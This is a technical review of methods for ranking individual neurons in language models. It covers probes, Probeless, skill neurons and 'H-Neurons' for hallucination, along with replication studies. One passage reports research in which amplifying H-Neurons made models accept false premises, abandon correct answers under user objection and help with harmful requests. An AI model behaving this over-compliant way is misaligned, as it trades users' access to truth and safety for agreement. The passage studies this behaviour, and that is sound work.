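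The gap between top and bottom is partly a product of the method. Dalvi and colleagues had set the two penalties by hand, which Durrani and colleagues found cumbersome and error-prone. They automated the choice by trying many pairs of values and keeping the pair with the highest score on

0.5 × (accuracy with top neurons − accuracy with bottom neurons) − 0.5 × (accuracy lost to the penalties)

The selection criterion favors classifier settings that make the top-ranked neurons look better than the bottom-ranked ones, so a large gap between the two groups afterwards is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems.

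Durrani and colleagues also ran control tasks to check for memorization. With all of BERT's neurons, the probe was 96% accurate on real parts of speech and about 82% accurate on arbitrary labels. With the top 400 neurons, accuracy on the real labels barely changed, but accuracy on the arbitrary ones fell to about 64%, so using fewer neurons reduced memorization but didn't eliminate it.

A high rank from the classifier doesn't show that a neuron matters to the model itself. When Dalvi and colleagues ablated neurons in the translation model, following the part-of-speech ranking damaged translations less than following a ranking made without labels. It did more damage than ablating the neurons that the label-free ranking placed last. They concluded that the linguistic rankings "are limited to the auxiliary task", meaning labeling rather than translation.

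### What NeuroX made reusable

The same group released its code as a toolkit. *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018) presented the original version, which worked with one machine translation library and let users rank neurons, view their activations on a text, ablate them and set their values by hand. *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023) describes a redesigned version that supports all Transformer models in Hugging Face's software library. It can also extract activations from other models written in the PyTorch framework.

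Models split words into tokens differently. BERT and GPT-2 both split "Mauritians" into four pieces, for example, but not the same four. The NeuroX toolkit combines the activations on a word's pieces into one value, so researchers can use the same labeled text for both models. It also offers several ranking methods through the same few commands, which makes it easy to switch between them.

The user still has to supply a model and a labeled text. If no labels exist, NeuroX can create them from a word list, a spelling pattern or a short program, such as one that marks every word ending in "-ing". This works for properties that a simple rule can detect, but a word's ending isn't enough to tell whether "building" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

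The labels describe the text, so one set of English labels can be used with any number of English models. But neuron 300 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 300 in another, so each new model needs new activations, a newly trained probe and a new ranking. Some of NeuroX's methods skip the probe, but all of them need labels. NeuroX therefore standardizes the procedure for producing a ranking, which doesn't guarantee that the ranking is good. Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani themselves warn that most of the methods rely on correlations, which may not reflect the knowledge a model uses in its predictions.

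### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identified two problems with this line of work. One is that researchers usually judged a ranking by the accuracy of the same probe that had produced it, so high accuracy might come from a good ranking or just from a good probe.

To separate the two, they compared three rankings on multilingual BERT (M-BERT), a version of BERT trained on many languages. Each ranking ordered the 768 neurons of one layer. They used text in nine languages, including Arabic and Turkish, and 13 grammatical attributes, such as number, gender and tense. Not every language has every attribute. With activations from layers 2, 7 and 12, this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

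Their Linear ranking is a variant of Linguistic Correlation Analysis that orders neurons by their average absolute weight across labels. In the noun and verb example, the averages for neurons 1, 2 and 3 are 3.5, 2.5 and 4, so neuron 3 ranks first. They made this change because the original algorithm selects equal numbers of neurons for each label, even if one label needs ten and another only two.

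The Gaussian ranking, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced in 2020, assumes that the activations for each label follow a bell curve. It first picks the neuron that best predicts the label under this assumption, then repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves the prediction when combined with those already picked.

Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking, Probeless, trains nothing. Let q(z) be a neuron's average activation on words with label z. The neuron's score is

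sum over all pairs of labels of |q(z) − q(z′)|

Suppose the attribute is tense and three neurons have these averages.

| Neuron | Past | Present | Future | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| B | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| C | −1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 6.0 |

The ranking is C, A, B. Neuron B is strongly active on every tense but scores low because its activation hardly depends on the tense. The score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies within each tense. If the standard deviation within each tense were 10 for neuron C and 0.05 for neuron A, C would still rank first, even though A would identify the tense almost perfectly and C would be nearly useless.

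Antverg and Belinkov then tried both probes, Linear and Gaussian, with seven rankings: each of the three in its normal order, each in reverse, and a random one. In almost half of the 156 combinations, every ranking in its normal order beat the random one, which beat every reversed one, as one would hope.

In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In some combinations, once the probes had enough neurons, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the Linear probe with its best neurons. In others, the Linear probe with a random or reversed ranking beat the Gaussian probe with its best neurons. Anyone who compared the methods by accuracy alone would have mistaken the probe's advantage for a better ranking.

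Memorization explains much of the Gaussian probe's success, since it memorized more than the Linear probe on control tasks. Memorizing helps most with parts of speech, where many labels, such as pronoun, cover a small, fixed set of words. The Gaussian probe failed where few or no informative neurons' activations followed a bell curve, and it was sometimes less accurate there than always guessing the most common label.

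The rankings were still useful. With the probe held fixed, the normal order usually did better than the random one, and the random one did better than the reverse. But when limited to a few neurons, the Linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, so a probe's own weights don't necessarily identify the best small set of neurons for it.

### Encoded information and used information

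The other problem is that a model may encode information without using it. To study whether M-BERT uses the information in its top-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov changed those neurons' activations, ran the remaining layers and looked at which word the model predicted. They did this in English, Spanish and French, where software could analyze the grammar of the predicted words.

The rankings made no clear difference in the ablation tests, and sometimes the reversed order worked better. In most cases, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, did not increase errors. With 600 to 700 neurons ablated, the model mostly predicted meaningless punctuation.

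They had more success with what they call translation, which shifts an activation from one label's average toward another's:

new activation = old activation + α × (q(z′) − q(z))

The multiplier α is largest for the top-ranked neuron and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked. A successful change alters the attribute and leaves the rest of the word alone, so a change of tense should turn "makes" into "made", not "prepared". Shifting the 50 neurons in layer 2 that Probeless had ranked highest for Spanish gender produced the intended change in 37% of words and some error in 49%. Setting the same neurons to zero produced the intended change in 0% of words and some error in 1%.

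The next table gives results for layer 12. Each cell shows the share of words that changed as intended and, in brackets, the number of neurons shifted. Both values are taken at the point where shifting more neurons brought little further gain.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
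| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Probeless did best in most of these experiments, although it usually trailed the other rankings on probe accuracy. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small sets of neurons in the probing tests, usually did worst. Antverg and Belinkov concluded that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it. Which ranking does best partly depends on the model, since Linear and Probeless were about equal on XLM-R, another multilingual model.

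Some of Probeless's lead probably comes from the way the test works. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between two label averages, and Probeless picks the neurons with the largest differences. Its neurons therefore tend to move further than those chosen by the other methods. In the tense example, changing past to future would move neuron C by 3α but neuron A by only 0.2α.

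Antverg and Belinkov set the highest α to 8, which moved the top neuron by eight times the distance between the two averages. This may be far more than a typo or a paraphrase would move it.

### A vote among six methods

Nobody has a list of the correct neurons for "noun" to check a ranking against. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) therefore asked how much different methods agree. They assumed that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative.

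They first showed again why probe accuracy is a poor way to evaluate neuron rankings. On a balanced part-of-speech task, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, a probe using 100 random neurons from a layer of BERT reached 92%, and one using the top 100 neurons from Probeless reached 96%.

They compared six methods: Linguistic Correlation Analysis, two versions of it that keep only one penalty each (Lasso keeps λ₁ and Ridge keeps λ₂), Gaussian, Probeless, and IoU, which applies Network Dissection's score to words instead of pixels. For each label, they took each method's top 10, 30 and 50 neurons and computed their Jaccard overlap with the neurons chosen by the other five. These are the average overlaps for parts of speech in BERT.

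| Method | Average overlap with the others |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | 0.258 |
| Lasso | 0.240 |
| Ridge | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 |

All six methods agree with one another more than chance would predict, but only modestly. The figure in the paper's summary, more than 60% of top neurons shared, holds only for the closest pairs. Linguistic Correlation Analysis shared up to 66% of its top neurons with Probeless and 64% with Lasso. (For two lists of equal length, sharing 66% of members gives a Jaccard overlap of 0.49.) Ridge shared at most 29% with any other method, although it differs from Linguistic Correlation Analysis only in lacking the λ₁ penalty. A seemingly minor choice in training the probe can therefore change most of the neurons on the list.

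Agreement also depends on the layer. On a second measure, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked neurons, Linguistic Correlation Analysis fell from 0.544 in layer 6 of BERT to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outvote a better one, and that a method that finds an entirely different set of valid neurons would score badly. The first problem is a real concern because three of the six methods are linear probes that differ only in their penalties. The agreement between Linguistic Correlation Analysis and Probeless is more informative, because one trains a probe and the other only compares averages. But all six methods rely on a statistical link between activations and labels, so even unanimous agreement would be evidence that the neurons encode the label but would not show whether the model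 uses them.

### Rankings tied to their labels

*SYNAPSE* criticizes earlier methods for depending on one task. That criticism fits these rankings well, although SYNAPSE also uses a linear probe to rank neurons. The labels define what counts as important, so rankings for parts of speech and for tense measure different things, and neither measures importance for the model as a whole. Adding or removing a label can reorder the list, as with the nouns and verbs above. The criticism about retraining doesn't apply, because only the probe needs training.

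Choosing labels that concern robustness might not solve this problem. For instance, NeuroX's labeling tool could mark misspelled words, and a probe could then rank neurons by how well they detect misspellings. But the ranking would look the same whether the model detects a typo and corrects for it or detects it and fails anyway.

More recent work still depends on labels. *ConceptTracer* (2026), for example, uses two measures of how neurons relate to concepts, and both start from known labels. It argues that frameworks for studying single neurons and predefined concepts are still underexplored.

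Some rankings seem less narrow than this suggests. Antverg and Belinkov found that, in layer 7 of M-BERT, 70 of Probeless's top 100 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish were also in its top 100 for French. Two random sets of 100 from the layer's 768 neurons would share about 13 (100 × 100 / 768). Someone with only Spanish labels could therefore have found most of the top French neurons. Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, likewise report that concepts have similar neuron distributions across languages in multilingual models.

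However, how well a ranking carries over between languages depends on the method. Linear rankings were less consistent across languages than Probeless rankings, and Gaussian rankings had almost no overlap. The Spanish and French lists also come from the same network and concern the same attribute, so they show that a ranking can carry over to a new language, which is easier than carrying over to a new model. Durrani and colleagues cite earlier research in which different architectures had similar representations overall but different individual neurons.

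## Hallucination neurons and their 2026 re-test

A neuron ranking can also use labels that mark the model's own mistakes. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented such a ranking for hallucinations, which are answers that sound plausible but are false. It reported that fewer than one in a thousand feed-forward neurons, which it called H-Neurons, are enough to predict whether a language model is hallucinating. A short list of neurons linked to real errors seems a much better basis for a robustness test than a list linked to nouns and verbs. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) re-tested the list.

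### From ten answers to a few neurons

Gao and colleagues had each model answer trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each, with some randomness in its word choice. To exclude lucky guesses and one-off slips, they kept only 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it answered wrongly all ten times without saying it didn't know. GPT-4o then marked the tokens that contained the actual answer, such as a name or a date, because filler such as "The answer is" is neither true nor false.

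They scored each neuron with a measure called CETT, which compares the neuron's contribution at a token with the output of its whole feed-forward layer:

CETT = length of (activation × outgoing weights) / length of the layer's output

In the toy layer with activations 2, 0 and 3, the output is (5, −3), which has length 5.83. Neuron 1 contributes (2, 0), which has length 2, so its score is 2 / 5.83, or 0.34. Neuron 3 contributes (3, −3) and scores 0.73. CETT measures the size of a contribution but not its direction, so a neuron that makes a true answer more likely can score as highly as one that makes it less likely.

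For each response, they averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens and, separately, over all other tokens. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish the answer tokens of false answers from everything else. Including correct answers in "everything else" keeps out neurons that respond to any factual claim, and including non-answer tokens keeps out neurons that process language in general.

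The probe minimizes the same formula as Linguistic Correlation Analysis, but without the penalty on squared weights (L2). The remaining penalty, L1, leaves few weights above zero. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons, and the strength of the penalty, λ, controls how many there are. Gao and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's own performance on TriviaQA with the H-Neurons suppressed. This favors lists of neurons whose removal does little harm. According to the notes to their code, thunlp's *H-Neurons*, using L2 instead of L1 usually makes the detector 1–3% more accurate, but L1 produces a short list of neurons for further study.

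### Claims about detection, control and origin

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on six models, using balanced sets of true and false answers. On new TriviaQA questions, the probes classified 70% to 84% of answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for probes that used the same number of random neurons. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, the original probes were 66% to 76% accurate. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, their accuracy ranged from 97% for Llama 3.3 70B to 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, and on the latter model the random-neuron probe did better.

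Gao and colleagues tested whether H-Neurons control the model's behavior by multiplying their activations by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise (such as cats having feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, dropped a correct answer when the user objected, or helped with a harmful request. Larger factors generally made all four more common, by about 3 percentage points per unit increase in the factor in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though some of the rates rose and fell. They concluded that H-Neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

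Over-compliance differs from getting ordinary factual questions wrong, and later attempts to control factual errors through such neurons found little effect. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, scaled H-Neurons in three models. Setting them to zero changed the hallucination rate by 0.2 points, and tripling them changed it by less than 0.1. Neither change was statistically significant. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tried to steer four models on medical questions. In 16 comparisons, targeted changes never did significantly better than control changes, although several of the tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could easily have missed a modest effect.

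Gao and colleagues concluded that H-Neurons emerge during pretraining, based on tests of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They applied their probes to these models without retraining the probes and measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. The AUROC was above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, for all six base models, and it exceeded 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. In most models, instruction training had also changed the weights of H-Neurons less than those of other neurons. Random neurons also beat chance on most of the question sets, so an AUROC above 0.5 is weak evidence, but the Mistral result is well above that level.

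### Repeating the search on Gemma

Cavus and colleagues chose H-Neurons as a test case for a wider family of claims, including those about skill neurons, whose activations predict a task's labels. They used two small Google models, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Each has 34 layers of 10,240 feed-forward neurons, or 348,160 in total. They trained separate probes on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of general questions from the web.

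Like Gao and colleagues, they used only questions that the model got right all ten times or wrong all ten times, but they labeled the responses differently. They used a simple program to look for the reference answer in each response, gave the whole response one label, and counted refusals as wrong. A question that the model declines to answer all ten times therefore counts as a hallucination, whereas Gao and colleagues would have excluded it. They also fixed the strength of the penalty instead of tuning it for each model.

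The table shows each probe's AUROC on held-out responses, with the number of neurons it selected in brackets.

| Question set | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 (9) | 0.735 (4) |
| BioASQ | 0.974 (8) | 0.955 (7) |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 (4) | 0.612 (2) |

Detection clearly works on TriviaQA and BioASQ but is weak on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues say that their margins on the first two sets exceed the original ones, but they define the margin as the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original paper uses the gap in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons.

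The 2026 re-test then applied five diagnostics, which check whether suppressing the neurons has a larger effect than suppressing random ones, whether the selected neurons have close substitutes, whether the same neurons are selected again from resampled data, whether a different penalty also selects them, and whether other datasets and models yield the same list.

### A small effect from suppression

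The re-test compared the H-Neurons with random neurons. Setting the nine TriviaQA H-Neurons in Gemma to zero lowered accuracy on 500 questions from 49.6% to 47.2% across five random seeds, a statistically significant drop. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so only one point of the 2.4-point drop is specific to the H-Neurons. That point may be noise, because the significance test compared suppression with the intact model, not with suppression of random neurons. In MedGemma, suppressing the seven BioASQ H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it.

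The direction of the effect is also odd. If these neurons caused false answers, switching them off should make the model more accurate, not less. A less compliant model may refuse more often, and refusals count as errors. Alternatively, the intervention may disrupt the model generally, which would fit the finding that doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, by 0.6 points in Gemma and 1.9 in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues didn't test the models' general abilities after the intervention and acknowledge that they can't rule out general disruption.

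### Why the L1 penalty picks arbitrarily

The remaining diagnostics concern the list of selected neurons. When several neurons carry the same information, small random differences in the sample can determine which of them an L1 penalty keeps.

Suppose neurons A and B are near-duplicates, and both are more active when the model hallucinates. In one sample of responses, average activation is higher on false answers than on correct ones, by 1.02 for A and 1.00 for B. The probe needs weights that turn these differences into a gap of 2 between the scores of false and correct answers. Here are three ways to do it.

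| Weight on A | Weight on B | L1 cost (sum of \|w\|) | L2 cost (sum of w²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 0 | 1.96 | 3.84 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 1.96 |

The L1 penalty is lowest when the probe uses A alone, so B gets a weight of zero and drops off the list. In a fresh sample, the differences might be 1.00 for A and 1.02 for B, and the probe would then use B alone. The two lists would have a Jaccard overlap of 0, although the model hasn't changed and both probes make almost the same predictions.

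An L2 penalty keeps both neurons, A and B, at about half the weight. A third neuron, C, with no duplicate and a weight of 1.5 would rank above both under L2, even though the L1 probe gives A a weight of 1.96. A large disagreement between L1 and L2 rankings is therefore a sign of duplicates.

### How stable the lists are

Cavus and colleagues looked for duplicates directly by correlating each selected neuron with the neurons the probe left out. They counted a correlation as high if its absolute value was above 0.7. To measure stability, they repeated the selection on five bootstrap resamples of the training data and averaged the Jaccard overlap between the resulting lists. They also trained a probe with an L2 penalty and took as many of its top neurons as the L1 probe had selected. These are the results for Gemma 3 4B.

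| Question set | Neurons selected | With a highly correlated partner | Bootstrap overlap | Also chosen with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the list. Not every partner is a true substitute, because at a correlation of 0.7 one neuron accounts for only about half of the variation in the other. But the highest correlations reached 0.97, close to the example of A and B.

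All the results fail the thresholds that Cavus and colleagues proposed: no more than about 30% of neurons with a correlated partner, a bootstrap overlap of at least 0.7, and at least 50% agreement between penalties. They describe these thresholds as rough guidelines, and BioASQ's overlap of 0.69 is only just too low. An overlap of 0.47 between lists of ten means that they share about six neurons, so the selection is far from random. But the agreement with L2 is only 0 to 25%, well below the threshold. The correlations partly cause this low agreement, so the two failures are not fully independent evidence.

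The TriviaQA row comes from a second run, which selected ten neurons instead of nine. Another run on NQ-Open, which had the weakest detection score, gave an AUROC of 0.702 instead of 0.628.

### Different lists, some shared signal

The last diagnostic compares lists from different datasets and models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists shared four neurons. Random lists of ten and eight neurons would share 0.0002 on average (10 × 8 / 348,160), so the overlap is very unlikely to be chance. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one neuron, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none, so no neuron was on all three lists. Three neurons were on both Gemma's TriviaQA list and MedGemma's BioASQ list. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also on Gemma's BioASQ list. Cavus and colleagues suggest testing this neuron alone but have not done so.

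A probe can work on a dataset even if it shares no neurons with the list selected for that dataset. In a separate run, a probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ. The signal appears to be present in many neurons, of which each probe uses a few. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee usable decisions, however. A probe trained on BioASQ reached 0.626 on TriviaQA, but with its original cutoff its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on false and on correct answers) was 50.2%, about the same as guessing.

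Probes transfer less well between less similar tasks. For each of five models, Vaddi and Vaddi trained probes on trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgment and software vulnerabilities. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 across domains. A probe trained on software questions in Nemotron-Mini-4B scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be hallucinations than wrong ones. Some of the test sets had as few as 26 examples, and Vaddi and Vaddi counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment in financial news. Cavus and colleagues' three datasets all contain factual questions, which probably explains much of why they found better transfer.

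### Is Gemma a special case?

The re-test covers two closely related models, and the checks for correlation, resampling and L2 agreement cover only one of them. Five resamples also give only a rough estimate of the average overlap. Cavus and colleagues changed the labeling and the penalty, so they didn't test exactly the lists that Gao and colleagues had found, and those changes may partly explain the unstable selection.

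Other work makes this less likely to be the main explanation. In 60 experiments on models from five developers, Vaddi and Vaddi repeated the selection with different random seeds and found an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467, almost the same as Gemma's on TriviaQA. They interpret this as moderate agreement and a sign of a genuine signal, but a genuine signal can exist even if the list of selected neurons is unstable. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied layer outputs instead of feed-forward neurons in versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. When they ranked neurons with an L1 probe on five different portions of the data, only four neurons were in the top 20 every time.

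Vankadaru and colleagues found that which neurons are selected hardly matters once the probe has enough of them. In BioMistral, a medical model, the best selected neurons gave an AUROC of 0.808, and 500 random neurons from the same layer gave 0.807. Ranking neurons by a simpler activation value instead of CETT changed the best AUROC by less than 0.01, even though the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons.

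The claim about detection holds up, at least for factual questions similar to those in training, and the overlap between some lists is too large to be chance. The evidence that suppressing these neurons has a small effect is more tentative. The evidence doesn't support the idea that the probe finds a unique, stable set of hallucination neurons. Lee and colleagues point out that a small group of neurons could still cause hallucinations while many others merely reflect them. A probe's weights can't distinguish the two groups, because a model may encode information without using it. The claim about pretraining remains open, since Cavus and colleagues didn't examine base models.

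### Comparing models by their H-Neurons

An unstable list of neurons can still support a good detector, but it is unreliable for comparing models. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model, repeats the search and finds that the new list has an overlap of 0.45 with the old one. This wouldn't show that fine-tuning had changed much of the mechanism behind hallucinations, because Gemma's TriviaQA lists overlapped by only 0.47 when nothing had changed except the sample of training data. Lists from separately trained models can't be compared this way because their neuron numbers don't correspond.

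The number of neurons found depends heavily on the penalty. Gao and colleagues report that 0.01% of Gemma 3 4B's neurons, or about 35, are H-Neurons. *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons*, Nguyen's replication on the same model and dataset, found 38, with nearly the same detection accuracy (76.5%, against 76.9%). Cavus and colleagues found nine or ten. Vankadaru and colleagues, using L1 probes on medical questions, found between 1,619 and 3,806. The documentation for *hprobes*, a library by Cavus, Rajendran and colleagues, describes its penalty setting as "lower = fewer neurons". Nguyen's top-ranked neuron also disappeared from the list when the penalty was weaker.

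Gao and colleagues report that the proportion of H-Neurons in Mistral 7B is 17 times that in Llama 3.1 8B. They tuned the penalty separately for each model, so the gap could reflect a difference between the models or between the penalties. The ratio doesn't measure how much more Mistral hallucinates.

The detection score (AUROC) is better suited to comparison because it was fairly steady between runs on TriviaQA and BioASQ. Calculating it requires a new probe and questions with known answers, but the model doesn't have to be retrained. However, AUROC measures how easily a probe can tell a model's false answers from its correct ones, so a model that is wrong 5% of the time can have the same score as one that is wrong 50% of the time.

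The choice of training questions also limits what the probe can learn about input robustness. Both research groups trained the probe only on questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. They left out questions it got right only some of the time, which are probably the ones where a typo or a paraphrase is most likely to change the result.

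## Skill neurons and performance on adversarial text

Researchers have tested skill neurons on text with typos or odd phrases, which the studies of hallucination neurons did not do. Skill neurons are feed-forward neurons whose activations predict the correct label in a task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) introduced them in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, and a year later researchers compared them on ordinary and adversarial text.

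### Finding a skill neuron with a soft prompt

The method starts with prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training a small number of added parameters while the model's own weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues put 127 extra vectors, together called a soft prompt, in front of each input to RoBERTa-base, a 2019 relative of BERT. The vectors occupy the positions of words but don't correspond to real words. Training adjusts them until the model fills a blank with the right label word, such as "Positive" or "Negative".

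RoBERTa lets every position draw on the whole input, so a neuron's activation at a soft-prompt position depends on the review that follows. For each neuron and position, Wang and colleagues take the mean activation over the training examples as a threshold. They treat an activation above the threshold as a vote for label 1 and anything else as a vote for label 0. The neuron's accuracy is the share of validation examples on which this vote is correct, and its predictivity is

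max(accuracy, 1 − accuracy)

Here are invented activations for two neurons on six reviews. Both neurons have a threshold of 0.5, and label 1 means "positive".

| Review | Label | Neuron A | A's vote | Neuron B | B's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

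Neuron A is right five times out of six, so its predictivity is 0.83. Neuron B is right only once, but its predictivity is also 0.83, because reversing its predictions would make it right five times.

Wang and colleagues repeat this at all 127 positions and keep the neuron's best result. They do so for five soft prompts, trained from different random starting points, and average the five results:

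predictivity of a neuron = average over five soft prompts of (its highest predictivity at any position)

The neurons with the highest averages are the skill neurons. When there are few examples, keeping each neuron's best position favors neurons that score well by chance. With six examples, a neuron whose predictions are random has a 22% chance of scoring 0.83 or more at any one position, and the best of 127 positions is kept. Wang and colleagues used at least 2,000 validation examples per task, so chance could have raised their scores only slightly.

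### How much one neuron predicts

On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the best single neuron was 91.6% accurate, almost the same as the whole model with its tuned prompt (91.8%). The best neuron also matched the model on QNLI, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question (86.0%, against 85.7%). The method did worst on tweets with three possible labels, where a small classifier that combined the best neurons for two yes-or-no subtasks reached 56.0%, compared with 70.0% for the model.

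Part of the skill neurons' predictive accuracy comes from the trained prompt. When random vectors replaced the tuned ones, the best neuron on SST-2 was 78.1% accurate. The best neuron in a network with random weights was 52.8% accurate, so the trained model contains relevant neurons before any prompt tuning. On MNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best neuron with random prompts was 39.8% accurate, not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

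As with probes, a neuron can predict the label without the model using it. To test whether the model used the top neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations, and accuracy fell much further than when they disturbed random neurons. In nine of the 12 layers, they also kept only the top 2% of neurons active and fixed the rest at their thresholds. With prompts tuned for this reduced model, accuracy was 89.3% on SST-2, a loss of 2.5 points, and 70.0% on MNLI, a loss of 6.8 points.

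*SYNAPSE*'s criticism about retraining applies only loosely, since nobody changes the model's weights. But each new task needs labeled examples and newly trained soft prompts, and each new model needs the whole procedure again. The experiments took about 1,000 GPU hours in total, for a model with 110 million parameters. The criticism about dependence on one task applies fully, because neuron rankings were similar for two sentiment datasets but not for sentiment and news topics.

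### The same neurons on adversarial text

Ackermann and Ohmer (2023), in *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning*, examined whether skill neurons stay predictive on adversarial text. They studied RoBERTa-base and the encoder of T5-base, which reads the input. They excluded T5's decoder, which writes the output, because it has no activations at the soft-prompt positions. For each dataset they used five soft prompts of 100 vectors each, all trained on ordinary text.

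The adversarial text came from AdvGLUE, a benchmark that alters the inputs of standard tasks in 14 ways, including typos, synonyms, paraphrases and distracting sentences. The table shows accuracy on three tasks with two labels each. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Task | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial | T5, ordinary | T5, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
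| QQP | 87.1% | 37.2% | 88.7% | 59.2% |
| QNLI | 90.4% | 45.1% | 92.4% | 60.1% |
| SST-2 | 98.7% | 45.3% | 94.0% | 45.4% |

Both models lost a lot of accuracy, and RoBERTa fell below 50% on all three tasks. T5 has a clear advantage only on QNLI, where the labels are balanced. It also seems more robust on QQP, but 59% of the question pairs in the adversarial version have the same label, so always giving that label would match T5's 59.2%.

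Ackermann and Ohmer then ranked the neurons by predictivity on the ordinary and the adversarial version of each task, using thresholds from the ordinary text in both cases. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Across the three tasks, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.84 for T5 and between −0.01 and 0.07 for RoBERTa. The neurons that best predicted the labels of ordinary text were therefore mostly still among the best on adversarial text in T5, but not in RoBERTa.

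Ackermann and Ohmer also ran a cross-suppression test. They suppressed the 1% to 15% of neurons that were most predictive on ordinary text, by setting them to zero, and measured accuracy on adversarial text. They then suppressed the neurons most predictive on adversarial text and measured accuracy on the adversarial data's ordinary counterpart. In T5, on QQP and QNLI, suppressing these neurons lowered accuracy more than suppressing random ones. In RoBERTa, it lowered accuracy no more than random suppression did, and sometimes less. They concluded that a model's robustness may be related to its ability to keep activating the relevant skill neurons on adversarial text.

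The RoBERTa half of the cross-suppression test is hard to interpret on adversarial text because the model's accuracy is only 37% or 45% on a two-label task, where random guessing would average 50%. Suppressing neurons may push the model's answers toward guessing, which would raise its accuracy even if those neurons mattered.

### Other reasons for T5's higher correlations

AdvGLUE's examples come from attacks on models based on BERT and RoBERTa. Ackermann and Ohmer think this probably explains T5's higher accuracy. It could also explain the correlations, since text designed to mislead RoBERTa is likely to disturb RoBERTa's neurons more than another model's. Attacks built against T5 might reverse the result.

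T5's activations are also sparse, so many of its neurons are at zero on most inputs. A neuron that is inactive on both versions of a task ranks near the bottom both times, which raises the correlation. Suppose half of a layer's neurons are always inactive and tie for last place, while the order of the other half on adversarial text is unrelated to their order on ordinary text. The rank correlation is still about 0.86, higher than any Ackermann and Ohmer measured. The raw correlations for the two models are therefore not directly comparable. But sparsity is unlikely to be the whole explanation for T5's higher correlations, because its correlations between unrelated tasks were lower than those between the two versions of one task. T5's correlations also remained higher than the other model's after Ackermann and Ohmer adjusted for T5's generally higher correlations.

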